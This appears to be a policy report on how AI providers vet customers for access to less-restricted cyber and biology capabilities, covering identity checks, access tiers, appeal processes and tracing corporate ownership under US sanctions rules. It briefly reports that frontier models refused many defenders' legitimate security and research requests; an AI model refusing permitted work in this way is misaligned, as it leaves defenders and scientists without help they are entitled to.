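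Under differential access, a 2025 cybersecurity proposal, a developer would also consider how much good a customer could do with the model. The developer would rate the model's cyber abilities in each area and use the highest rating. It would promote weak models widely, manage access to stronger ones, and deny the most dangerous to everyone except a few defenders. It would choose these defenders by how securely and competently they could use the model and by how much other people depend on them.

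Under this scheme, a large maker of operating systems might get a model with few safeguards. The penetration testers might get one that writes demonstration exploits but won't plan a full attack on a named target. A water company is a harder case, because an attack on it could hurt many people, but its own security may be too weak to keep a dangerous tool safe. The developer could have a specialist firm run the model on the company's behalf. A score based only on risk would have given the company a poor rating and no such alternative.

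Differential access could widen the gap between big companies and small defenders, because big companies find it easiest to show that they are mature and important. And if the developer restricts access too much, attackers with a comparable model from elsewhere will face defenders who have nothing similar.

Toh and Jain sort AI systems, rather than customers, into three tiers. "AI for Learning" covers deliberately limited systems that anyone may use anonymously. "AI for Exploration" is for research and development, and requires registration and identity checks, which become stricter as capability rises. Only vetted organisations may use "Full-Scale Frontier AI", and the operator records their use and can cut it off.

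Four factors each indicate a tier for a system: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The system is assigned the highest of these tiers, so a developer can't lower a powerful system's tier by saying it is for schools. Toh and Jain want regulators or national AI safety institutes to run the scheme, because if developers assigned the tiers themselves, nobody would verify them.

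This rule goes further than the floor in the example, since any single factor can put a system in the top tier. That makes some sense for systems, but it would work badly for customers. The student has the maximum 15 points for weak evidence, so he would need enhanced checks to get help with his coursework. The autonomy rule also seems too broad. It pushes any system that works for extended periods with authority over outside actions towards the top tier, and this could include a routine bookkeeping agent. Toh and Jain haven't tested the model, and they acknowledge that restricting frontier systems concentrates power in fewer hands.

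### Should ordinary users face checks?

The Cato Institute argues against laws that would force AI companies to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks widely. It breaks the case for such laws into eight premises and accepts only the starting point, that Americans are generally free to do business with each other and decide what records to keep. On this view, ordinary use of a model is private, and anyone who wants to change that has to justify it. This view still allows voluntary checks by providers, since companies and customers can make their own arrangements.

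Supporters of a mandate must show that some class of transactions is especially risky. Cato doubts that anyone could separate risky cyber work from routine cyber work. Penetration testing, vulnerability research and ordinary software repairs might all count as "cyber-related activity". A company facing penalties for missing a dangerous customer would flag every borderline case, and some firms might give up security work to avoid the scrutiny.

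The next premise in the case for know-your-customer (KYC) checks is that milder remedies are inadequate. Cato lists heavier penalties for cybercrime, more money for enforcement and support for better security practices, and says nobody has tested these rigorously enough to justify moving on to KYC. This is a fair demand, but heavier penalties won't deter a criminal in a country that ignores American courts, and Cato later points out that a US subpoena carries little weight abroad. An AI company can still refuse to serve a customer abroad, because that doesn't require a subpoena.

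Cato disputes that collecting more information reduces crime, using banking as its example. By Cato's count, the US bank-reporting regime cost $59 billion in a single year and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, or about one per 100,000 reports. The comparison leaves out investigations by other agencies and any crimes that the checks deterred. Still, in 1994 Congress ordered a cut of at least 30% in reports of cash transactions, and in 2001 it complained that their volume was again interfering with law enforcement.

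Another premise is that a company can tell when a customer is doing something risky. Cato objects that a security tester for a rural hospital system and a member of a ransomware gang may send identical requests. If the company asks for more information, Cato argues, the tester will answer truthfully and the criminal will lie, so the checks will "filter for candor, more so than criminality".

This is a good argument against questionnaires, but a weaker one against evidence from third parties, such as a letter that the provider has confirmed with the hospital, because forging that takes more work than lying on a form. However, no check by a single company can prevent the criminal from going to another provider or running an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on his own computer.

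Cato also argues that the collected information could do harm. Descriptions of thousands of customers' security work would show which firms were testing which systems and where the weak points were, so anyone who stole them would have a list of targets. Researchers and journalists might stop asking how exploits work if they knew the government could read their questions. The risk of theft is just as serious when a provider collects the information voluntarily.

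The last two premises are that detection leads to enforcement and that enforcement serves the public. Cato expects underfunded agencies to avoid difficult foreign cases and pursue startups, which find compliance more expensive than large companies do. That would help established AI companies.

Cato does accept KYC checks when a company gives a small group of partners early access to its most capable systems. This suggests that companies could answer its objections by checking only the customers who want to use a few dangerous capabilities.

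An estimate in Wybitul's paper helps to test the reply. Using 1 million anonymised conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Wybitul estimated that a crude system that demands verification for every question related to pathogens would affect 0.85% of requests. For comparison, an existing type of safety classifier wrongly refuses around 0.5%, according to the paper.

The estimate is rough. Wybitul selected conversation topics by keywords, which included "virus" but also "neuro", so the estimate probably includes many conversations unrelated to pathogens. The data also covered only the free and Pro versions of the chat service, and businesses that use the API may ask for different things.

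A small share of requests can also affect a large share of people. If every user had 100 conversations a year and the 0.85% fell at random, about 57% of users would meet the check at least once that year. The questions must cluster among biologists and students, so the real share is lower, but the estimate doesn't show by how much.

The reply looks weaker for cybersecurity. Wybitul gives no estimate for that field, and Cato's point about blurred boundaries applies most strongly there because programmers routinely fix security flaws. A provider could require verification only for working exploits and leave explanations and repairs open. Fewer people would then have to verify themselves, but attackers would get more help without any check.

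Wybitul has a better answer to the privacy concern for requests that the model already refuses. If a provider asks for verification only in those cases, legitimate users can accept the refusal, as they do now, or verify themselves and get an answer. Nobody has to give up privacy to keep the access they already had. But the provider decides what the model refuses, so it could start refusing more questions and then answer them only for users who provide an identity document. Wybitul's plan to restrict some knowledge that is now freely available would do this deliberately, for safety.

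If the provider checked only customers who ask for dangerous capabilities, it would vet the penetration testers and the laboratory but not the student. It would also miss the Singapore company, which asks for nothing dangerous but might be distilling the model or reselling access to a restricted party. To cover that case, the provider would have to check bulk buyers too. This needn't affect ordinary users, but it would put more of the burden on young companies, which Cato already expects to suffer most.

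## Checking who an applicant is and what work they do

Before a provider lets a penetration tester use a model to write exploits, it needs to know that she is who she claims to be and that her clients have agreed to let her attack their systems. Her passport is good evidence of her identity but not of her clients' consent. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore check identity and, for their riskiest capabilities, also ask about the applicant's work.

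### Matching a person to a document

An online identity check usually has three parts. Software examines pictures of an identity document for signs of forgery. The applicant takes a live selfie, which makes it harder to pass with somebody else's photograph. The software then compares the selfie with the portrait on the document and accepts the applicant if the resemblance is above a set threshold.

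Claude users may face an identity check when they try to use certain capabilities, or during routine checks of the platform, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. They need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and possibly a phone or webcam to take a selfie. An outside company, Persona, runs the check, which typically takes under five minutes. Photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs aren't accepted. Nor are student cards and employee badges, which would give some evidence of what the applicant does but are easier to fake.

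When an applicant passes an ID check, the provider learns that she has an apparently genuine document and looks like the portrait on it, but not who employs her or what she wants the model for.

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a separate check for businesses. The applicant gives the organisation's legal name and address and, if OpenAI asks, a tax or registration number, official documents and proof of authority to act for the organisation. OpenAI may compare these with official registration or tax records and screen the business for compliance risks. A match with the register shows that the company exists but not that it does any security work, and many registers don't show who ultimately owns a company.

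OpenAI also limits how many times one person can complete verification. When it introduced organisation verification in April 2025, each identity document could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Now an individual can verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block someone who tries to verify several. This makes it harder for one person to verify dozens of accounts for other people, but it also inconveniences freelancers who manage accounts for several small companies.

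### Protecting the account afterwards

An identity check happens only once, so it doesn't stop someone who later steals the account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes identity proofing, which connects a real person to an account, from a hardware-backed passkey, which protects that account at later logins.

Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required hardware keys from individual members of Daybreak, its trusted access programme for cybersecurity. It announced the rule in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) and gave existing members until 1 October to comply. Members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT, but with the standard safeguards.

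A hardware key is a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. When its owner registers it, the key creates a secret code that stays on the device and a matching public code that goes to OpenAI. At each login, OpenAI sends a new random number, the key signs it with the secret code, and OpenAI checks the signature with the public code. The key signs only for the website where its owner registered it, so a fake login page can't collect anything that works on the real one.

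OpenAI requires a certified physical key whose secret can't be copied to another device, and the key must send signed information about which model of key it is during registration. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify. The account-security setting that Daybreak requires also turns off passwords and login codes sent by email or text message, because a thief could otherwise use these weaker methods to log in without the key.

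The stricter rules make it easier for honest people to lock themselves out. Someone who loses her keys can use a saved recovery code to start regaining access, but must then wait 48 hours. If she loses every sign-in method and recovery code, she may never get the account back.

The key shows only that whoever is logging in has the device. The person in the passport photograph could have given the key to a colleague or rented out the whole account.

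### Errors and appeals

Both companies' help pages give no figures for how often the checks reject honest people or accept forged documents, and they cite no independent tests. Outsiders therefore can't tell how accurate the checks are.

Those rates matter because honest applicants probably far outnumber impostors. Suppose 100,000 honest people and 100 impostors apply, and the check wrongly rejects 2% of the honest people and catches 90% of the impostors. Ten impostors pass, and the check rejects 2,090 people, about 96% of whom are honest. A stricter threshold for matching faces would catch more impostors but reject more honest people.

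A generous appeals process would therefore mostly help honest people, but it would also give impostors more chances. If an impostor has a 10% chance of passing on each independent attempt, three attempts give him a 27% chance of passing at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a bad forgery will probably fail every time, but he could return with a better one.

Anthropic is the more lenient of the two companies. It lets users try verification several times and then contact it through a form, and its staff can look at the verification records when they review an appeal. If Anthropic bans an account after verification, for example because it believes the user is under 18 or signed up from an unsupported location, the user can also log in and appeal the ban.

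OpenAI says nobody at the company can manually override a verification result or give details about it. A notice tells the user whether a retry or appeal is available, and people who fail keep the access they already had. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complained that OpenAI rejected him on his first attempt, although the software had reported that the process succeeded. His account is unconfirmed, but someone in his position can do little more than ask other users for possible reasons, as he did.

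OpenAI has admitted that its verification process had a technical fault. It removed access from the individual Daybreak members affected and apologised. They had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI hasn't explained in its help pages what the fault was or how many people lost access. If the fault had let people through without a proper check, removing them was reasonable, but a security researcher in the middle of a project would still have lost her tools because of OpenAI's error.

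### What happens to the identity data

Persona stores users' identity documents and selfies. Anthropic can view them through Persona's system when it needs to but doesn't keep copies, so someone who broke into Anthropic's own systems wouldn't find them stored there. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data, and its contract requires Persona to delete the data within limits that Anthropic sets.

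Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who people are, but Persona may also use it to improve its fraud prevention, and either company may have to hand it over in response to a valid legal demand.

OpenAI's trusted access checks also go through Persona, according to Biometric Update, so a single break-in there could expose customers of both providers. *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, warns that biometric data could be lost to hackers or "auctioned off" if a verification company went bankrupt. The post gives no example of this happening to Persona. But the harm would be hard to undo, because users can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password.

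A thief who linked the documents to the access programmes would also learn whose accounts could produce exploits and so were worth stealing. A provider could reduce this risk by deleting the images soon after the check and keeping only the result. But it would then have less evidence when someone appealed, and would be less able to notice the same face under two names.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

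Anthropic was already vetting some customers by hand in 2025. When it gave users models without certain output restrictions, it checked whether their organisations were legitimate, whether they complied with its policies, and how well they protected information. It later set up the Cyber Verification Program, which at first had a single level that gave approved defenders reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026, it expanded the programme to three tiers and moved Project Glasswing members into the highest, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

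Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in early December, describes a tiered program that customers don't need to join for everyday work such as reviewing code and fixing known flaws. They may need to join if Claude's safeguards block their legitimate security work. Approval covers work on the customer's own systems and independent research such as bug bounties (rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws). Serving clients requires separate approval.

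Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. Organisations and individuals apply by verifying their identity or business, describing their security work and accepting the terms. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Organisations have no default limit on the number of users.

Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development, and only organisations can apply. An established testing firm needs one independent credential in its own name, such as an accreditation, full membership of an international forum of security response teams, or recent credit for a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws). Anthropic also accepts firms authorised to assign CVE numbers.

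A smaller firm without any of these must have a business registration at least a year old, publish information about its testing services, and have at least two testers certified in offensive security. It must also supply a recent client reference, contract or test report, with confidential details removed where necessary.

A company's internal team must provide evidence of the company's wider security programme, such as a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, give its approximate size and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs certified testers, published work or a redacted report from an internal test. Government teams face similar requirements but don't have to prove they have a wider security programme. Anthropic doesn't guarantee approval, even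 to applicants who provide all the right evidence.

An organisation with Red Team Access can have up to 75 approved users, all of whom must belong to the team named in the application. Anthropic aims to review applications within two weeks, but as of early December reviews were taking longer because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for Defense Access can use it while they wait.

Specialized Access is for high-risk testing of systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Even an applicant that runs a power grid must show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. The limit is 25 users, and Anthropic sets no target for review times.

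Anthropic reviews each of these applications "in depth in collaboration with the US government", but doesn't explain what the government checks or whether officials can veto an applicant. A foreign power company that wants this tier must therefore accept some scrutiny by US officials without knowing how much influence they have over the decision.

### How good is the evidence?

The best evidence in Anthropic's programme comes from third parties. Anthropic asks for links to public registers and the websites of organisations that issue certificates, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must match the applicant's. The Cato Institute complains that checks miss liars, but this complaint is weaker when the evidence comes from third parties.

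But some of the evidence proves only skill, not good intentions. A recent CVE credit shows that the firm found a publicly recorded flaw, but a group that reports one flaw and sells others to criminals could earn the same credit.

Anthropic accepts the applicant's own declaration on some important points, including background checks on staff and advance permission for each test. A small firm's client reference may show that one past client agreed to a test, but it doesn't show that the next target will agree.

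The security requirements also rely partly on trust. For Defense Access, an organisation declares that its staff use more than a password to log in and that it replaces its API keys (the codes that let software use the account) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, members will need a phishing-resistant login method and can no longer use long-lived API keys. For the two higher tiers, the organisation must also declare that staff use company devices and that it controls outgoing network connections.

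Anthropic can enforce some of these rules through software, but it can't use software to confirm that a manager carried out a background check. An organisation that uses Anthropic's developer console has to put approved staff in a separate workspace, and access stays off until that workspace meets the technical requirements. If the organisation exceeds its user limit, every workspace loses access until it removes the extra users.

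The programme also requires data retention, except for internal use by organisations that already have a data retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic is developing a system that would let eligible customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. When Anthropic keeps no data, it relies much more on having admitted the right people.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

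OpenAI's programme has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which replaced the earlier levels of Trusted Access for Cyber in August. At the time, many defenders were finding that frontier models refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

The Blue tier resembles Defense Access and is open to organisations and individuals. An individual must be at least 18, pay for a suitable plan, set up a hardware key and pass an identity check. The Red tier resembles Red Team Access. OpenAI offers it only to organisations, with a few exceptions. Neither tier covers serving outside customers.

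Anthropic offers the same recent models in every tier and varies the safeguards, while OpenAI varies both the safeguards and the models. OpenAI's specialised cyber models are available only through Red, and the latest, GPT-6 Cyber, needs a further approval. Blue members can use the newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, but only with standard safeguards.

OpenAI is also vaguer about how it decides. It considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", but its help pages don't list accepted credentials as Anthropic's do. This leaves reviewers free to admit a good applicant with an unusual background, and gives dishonest applicants less guidance on what to fake. But applicants can't tell in advance whether they have enough evidence.

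| Tier | Who may apply | Main evidence | User limit | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business check, description of work | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Also a record of offensive security work | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Also authority to test critical systems | 25 | None |
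| Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Identity check for individuals, review for organisations | None published | None published |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations, with a few exceptions | Separate review and stronger verification | None published | None published |

Approval for Daybreak doesn't entitle a customer to zero data retention, and OpenAI tells customers who need it to ask their OpenAI contact. A project with zero data retention must set up an extra safety process before it can use GPT-6 Cyber. Specialized Access gives government a role in reviewing applicants, but OpenAI's help pages describe no such role.

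### What the tiers unlock

Anthropic tested how much each tier changes what a customer can do, using CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten challenges, with the safeguards set for different tiers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*.

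| Access | Attempts | Attempts that safeguards blocked | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 50 | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 50 | 0 | 34 |

The 16 failures under Red Team Access came from the model's limits, since the safeguards didn't block anything. The four successes under Defense Access could be spread across four challenges or all come from one that the safeguards handle badly. Either way, a person who passes the lightest checks can sometimes complete this kind of operation.

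These figures measure how well the safeguards work, not whether Anthropic admitted the right people, because someone who stole a Red Team account could expect to succeed about as often as the honest tester who owned it.

OpenAI ran a comparable test in August, using requests for advanced help such as developing exploits and getting past login systems. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue made little difference because it removed only the separate system that screens requests, and the model itself still refused most of the dangerous ones.

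The two tests aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI counted how often the model answered and Anthropic counted how often it completed an operation. But in both tests, the rate was much higher in the next tier than in the lower one. This supports lighter checks for the lower tier, where an attacker who is wrongly admitted gets much less of the most dangerous help. It also means the evidence about applicants for Red Team Access and Daybreak Red has to be good, because the remaining safeguards do little to stop requests for that help.

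Access can also bring large benefits. Between April and July 2026, Project Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems, according to Help Net Security. If slow or overly strict checks had kept these partners out, many of those flaws might have stayed open longer.

### Access for biologists

Biologists have a similar problem with safeguards. In August, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and that requests on dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology went to another model, Opus 5. The next month, it said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it had worked with the US government to set up an access programme for the biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1, and that it expected to open enrolment for scientists soon.

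OpenAI has several programmes for life scientists. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers its general models and is for organisations rather than individuals. The person applying must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply. The proposed research must also fit the institution's mission. For example, a vaccine laboratory could plausibly ask to study viral proteins.

The terms of this programme make the institution responsible for its own staff. OpenAI asks it to confirm that it has ways to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person who oversees access. The institution must tell OpenAI about suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. Making a false statement in the application, or failing to report a change in the facts, counts as a material breach of contract. This gives an honest institution a strong reason to be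 careful, but the threat of ending the contract won't deter someone who needs the model for only a week.

GPT-Rosalind, a family of models that OpenAI built for the life sciences, has two tiers, Discovery and Research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says Discovery suits everyday work, such as planning experiments and analysing data, while Research supports more advanced biology and requires additional approval. Discovery has stricter monitoring, which partly makes up for its lighter approval process. An authorised member of the organisation applies, and a verified owner or administrator must then give final approval, so a junior researcher can't sign up the whole institution alone.

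Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for GPT-Rosalind since 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI also offers access to vetted developers and government partners who work on defences against biological threats (OpenAI, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).

Feldman, Feldman and Antón (2026) propose a more general scheme for AI tools that design proteins and predict their structure. They argue that filters work badly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do. A filter may recognise a known toxin but miss a new protein that does the same damage. They therefore want research institutions and the companies that host the models to share responsibility.

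The three "tiers" in their scheme are layers of protection rather than classes of customer. In the first, a university or other institution vouches for its researchers and takes responsibility for vetting them. In the second, software compares the tool's outputs with known biological sequences and estimates what those outputs might do. In the third, the host watches for behaviour that doesn't fit the researcher's declared purpose. For example, if someone who said she was studying plant enzymes began designing variants of a human virus, the host could ask her why.

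Feldman and colleagues believe that institutions could start immediately, without new laws. The advantage of the first layer is that a university knows its staff far better than a provider does and can question or suspend them. But the university wants its researchers to have good tools, and may approve everyone unless it faces consequences for mistakes. It also knows more about its employees' qualifications than about their intentions. The second layer has the same weakness that Feldman and colleagues see in existing filters, so the third layer matters a great deal.

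A recent case shows the limits of scientific credentials. Anthropic cut off several researchers whose activity looked close to bioweapons research, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which cites The New York Times. They had reportedly hidden their location and the purpose of their work. Anthropic doesn't know whether they were trying to make a weapon. Proof that they were trained biologists wouldn't have settled the question, since either a vaccine project or a weapons project might employ them. The concealment was more informative, and Anthropic discovered it from their behaviour after they had gained access.

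### Who gets shut out?

Credential requirements favour established applicants. Suppose two talented penetration testers in Nairobi started a firm six months ago. They have certificates and satisfied clients, but they can't use Anthropic's route for small firms because their business registration isn't a year old. As individuals, they could get only Defense Access, which isn't meant for penetration testing.

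A recent CVE credit in a firm's name could replace the whole list of requirements for small firms. Anthropic allows ordinary users of Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them, so the firm could use that model to help earn the credit. The CVE option is a good feature of the programme because it lets newcomers prove themselves through useful work rather than age or size. But it doesn't help a firm that specialises in testing clients' private networks, where it may never find a flaw that belongs in a public catalogue.

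OpenAI considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which may also favour large organisations. A company that protects millions of people can make that case more easily than a student who has just learned to find flaws. Daybreak doesn't accept 17-year-olds, however capable they are.

Applicants in some countries face further barriers. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI accepts identity documents only from supported countries and territories. A hardware key, a paid plan and professional certificates cost little for an American bank but may be expensive for a researcher in Malawi. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check online, which puts applicants at a disadvantage if their country's business register isn't on the internet.

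In biology, access often depends on the applicant's institution. OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories, which includes free places, is open only to laboratories at US universities. A university in Ghana can also apply for GPT-Rosalind, but only under a business agreement. An independent biologist has no comparable route. OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to selected institutions with service agreements. In describing the program, the company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

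These exclusions harm safety as well as fairness. Attackers can target a hospital in Malawi from anywhere, and the people best placed to protect it may be local testers who can't get the tools.

A provider could accept more kinds of proof from newcomers. If it dropped the requirements instead, attackers could describe themselves as newcomers. A national computer emergency team could vouch for young security firms in its country, much as universities would vouch for biologists under the scheme from Feldman and colleagues. The team would need something to lose if it vouched carelessly, such as its own access. The provider could start these firms with a few users and close monitoring, then relax the limits as they build a record.

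## Tracing who owns and controls an organisation

A company can pass every check of its registration and staff and still belong to a restricted party through two or three other companies. For example, a software firm in Dublin might ask a provider for a model that writes exploits. The firm appears in the Irish company register, and its founder has a valid passport and a good record in security testing. He owns half of the firm, and a holding company in Luxembourg owns the other half. The provider can't tell whether it may serve the firm until it knows who owns the holding company, and who owns that owner.

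### The procedure

1. Confirm that the applicant exists. Look it up in the official register under its legal name and registration number, because a brand name may belong to several companies.
2. Get an ownership chart from the applicant. It should give every shareholder at every layer, with percentages and countries, until it reaches living people, a government or a company with widely traded shares.
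3. Check each layer against a record that the applicant didn't write.
4. Screen every name on the chart, including directors, against the sanctions and export lists. Compare each company's headquarters with the provider's own list of countries.
5. Look for control that doesn't show up in shareholdings.
6. Write down the conclusion, the evidence for it, the date and how sure the reviewer is.

The chart comes before the search because it gives the provider specific claims to check. If the chart names two Luxembourg residents as the holding company's owners, but a Luxembourg filing names a Hong Kong company, the provider has learned much more than it would from an empty search result.

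For the third step, an extract the provider orders from the registrar is better than a copy the applicant sends. But registers mostly contain what companies have reported, so it helps to check another kind of record too, such as the annual reports of listed companies, which often name their subsidiaries. A parent's report might list the Dublin firm even if the firm left the parent off its chart.

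Each layer of ownership adds uncertainty. If a provider is 90% sure about each of three layers, and errors are independent, it can be only about 73% sure of the whole chain. The file should therefore record the provider's confidence in each layer. National Law Review advises exporters to keep the ownership percentages and the reasoning behind each screening decision. The next reviewer will need both when the firm's owners change.

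### A chain of three companies

The provider discovers that a restricted company in Shanghai holds 60% of a company in Hong Kong, A, which holds 55% of the Luxembourg holding company, B. B holds exactly 50% of the Dublin firm.

One way to measure the Shanghai company's stake in the Dublin firm is to multiply the holdings, which gives 60% × 55% × 50% = 16.5%, roughly its share of the firm's profits. This is well below the 25% at which American banks must identify an owner, so a form that copied the banks' threshold wouldn't reveal the tie.

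The US 50 percent rules apply to each layer of ownership in turn. If restricted parties hold 50% or more of a company, that company counts as restricted too, and its entire stake in a company below it counts as restricted ownership. Kharon, which sells screening data, says the calculation "resets" at each layer.

| Company | Largest holder | Shanghai company's multiplied stake | Rule of 50% or more | Rule of more than 50% |
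|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Hong Kong) | Shanghai company, 60% | 60% | Caught | Caught |
| B (Luxembourg) | A, 55% | 33% | Caught | Caught |
| Dublin firm | B, 50% (the founder holds the rest) | 16.5% | Caught | Not caught |

The last column uses Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement how to count indirect holdings, but the Dublin firm falls outside the threshold by either method.

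The provider's next step depends on why the Shanghai company is restricted. If OFAC has blocked it, the Dublin firm counts as blocked too, and the provider must refuse. If it is on the Entity List, the Dublin firm is free of the export restrictions only while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. If only Anthropic's terms exclude it, Anthropic has to find out whether the Shanghai company controls the Dublin firm in some other way, because the ownership percentages don't show this.

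If A instead held only 49% of B, and B owned the whole Dublin firm, the Shanghai company's multiplied stake would rise to 29.4%, enough to appear on the bank's form. But the 50 percent rules would no longer cover the Dublin firm, because A would own less than half of B. So a provider will miss some restricted firms if it collects only the final percentages, and some large stakes if it looks only for majorities.

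The Affiliates Rule adds stakes together, as OFAC's rule does. In the official text, Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), BIS gives the example of an unlisted company owned 35% by one company on the Entity List and 15% by another. Together the stakes reach 50%, so the unlisted company faces the same restrictions, as does any foreign company in which it holds at least half. If the two owners face different licensing requirements, the stricter ones apply, even if they come from the owner with the smaller stake.

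On a form with a 25% threshold, this company could truthfully name the 35% owner and leave out the other, and the provider would look no further. Five restricted owners with 10% each wouldn't appear on the form. It is safer to ask for every shareholder above a low threshold, perhaps 5%, and to ask separately whether any restricted party has a stake of any size.

If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but can't find out how much, the Affiliates Rule requires it to resolve the question, get a licence or find an applicable exception before shipping. BIS can also hold exporters liable for honest mistakes about ownership. The suspension also covers the requirement to resolve unknown stakes, according to a Federal Register notice, but the requirement is still a sensible default for an AI provider, because a restricted owner with a stake of unknown size is a much worse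 sign than missing ownership information.

The Affiliates Rule applies only downwards, so owning a listed company doesn't make an unlisted parent restricted. A provider should still ask about an applicant's subsidiaries, because a parent with an account could easily let a listed subsidiary use it.

### Control without a majority

Since July 2026, Maltese companies have had to take active steps to find anyone who controls them by means other than registered shares. Mondaq's *Malta’s Beneficial Ownership Regime After Legal Notice 184 Of 2026* lists places to look, including shareholders' agreements, rights to appoint or remove directors, pledged shares that carry votes, and shares held in relatives' names but controlled by one family member. A provider can ask an applicant for documents on these arrangements.

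B and the founder each hold half of the Dublin firm's shares, but if their agreement lets B appoint three of the five directors, B can probably run the firm. It also matters what an investor can veto. Minority investors can often veto a sale of the company or an issue of new shares, to protect their money. A veto over the annual budget, the choice of chief executive or the choice of customers gives an investor much more influence over what the firm does.

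A company can control another through contracts instead of shares. Many Chinese internet companies have raised foreign money through an offshore company that owns no shares in the Chinese business. Contracts with the registered owners give the offshore company the profits and the votes. A restricted company could control an applicant in a similar way, and the share register would show only the registered owners. The evidence of control would be in loan agreements, licences and powers of attorney.

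A nominee holds shares in his own name for somebody else. This is legal in many places and can have an innocent purpose, such as keeping a wealthy family's investments private. The provider should find out who paid for the shares, who receives the dividends and who tells the nominee how to vote. If a 24-year-old with no other business owns a company worth €5 million, he should be able to explain where the money came from.

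Convertible debt is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. If a firm has issued 1 million shares and a restricted investor can convert its loan into 1.5 million new ones, the investor owns none of the firm today but would own 60% of it after converting. Even before conversion, the founder has good reason to do what the investor wants. The provider should therefore calculate ownership both before and after conversion.

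A restricted party can also influence a firm without having any legal rights over it. If one customer provides 80% of a firm's revenue, the firm will find it hard to refuse that customer a favour. But plenty of small suppliers depend on one large customer and give it only what it ordered. The same goes for a research group with a single funder. The provider should ask what the customer or funder receives, especially whether it will get the model's outputs.

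State direction is harder to document because the state's power may come from its laws rather than from an agreement the provider could read. Sometimes there are visible signs, such as the stakes of about 1%, along with a board seat, that Chinese state funds have taken in subsidiaries of some technology companies. A test based on ownership percentages would miss such a stake, but Anthropic's wider test of control could take the board seat into account.

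A university is often linked to an organisation of concern through one of its staff. For example, a professor at a German university might also have a part-time post at a Chinese university on the Entity List. The post gives the Chinese university no ownership of the German one, and may involve only a summer course. The provider should ask who funds the professor's project, who will use the account and whether the second employer has any claim on the results. It can compare the answers with the professor's publications, which normally list affiliations and grants. If doubts remain about the project, the provider can withhold access for it and still serve the rest of the university.

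In the Affiliates Rule, BIS calls a significant minority stake or shared board members a "Red Flag", which means the exporter should investigate further. Neither is enough by itself to make the customer restricted. A provider could treat most of the signs in this section the same way.

### Where the records run out

The United States nearly had a national record of company owners. A 2021 law was expected to make more than 32 million entities report their owners to FinCEN. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, which left about 20,000 foreign companies still required to report, according to Mayer Brown's *End Of The Road* (2025). In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and said it would delete the information that US persons had already reported.

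Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) points out that a foreign owner may now be able to avoid reporting by forming an American company. Such a company still faces other scrutiny, for instance when it opens a bank account. AI providers never had access to FinCEN's database, so the change affects them less directly. But an American company no longer has to give the government a statement of its ownership that investigators could later compare with what the company told a provider.

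The European Union has registers of beneficial owners, but public access to them is limited. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that opening them to the general public violated privacy rights. Newer EU rules open them to authorities, to businesses with anti-money-laundering duties, such as banks, and to people with a "legitimate interest". According to Mondaq's *AMLD6 And Beneficial Ownership Central Registers*, this last group includes journalists and parties considering a transaction with the organisation.

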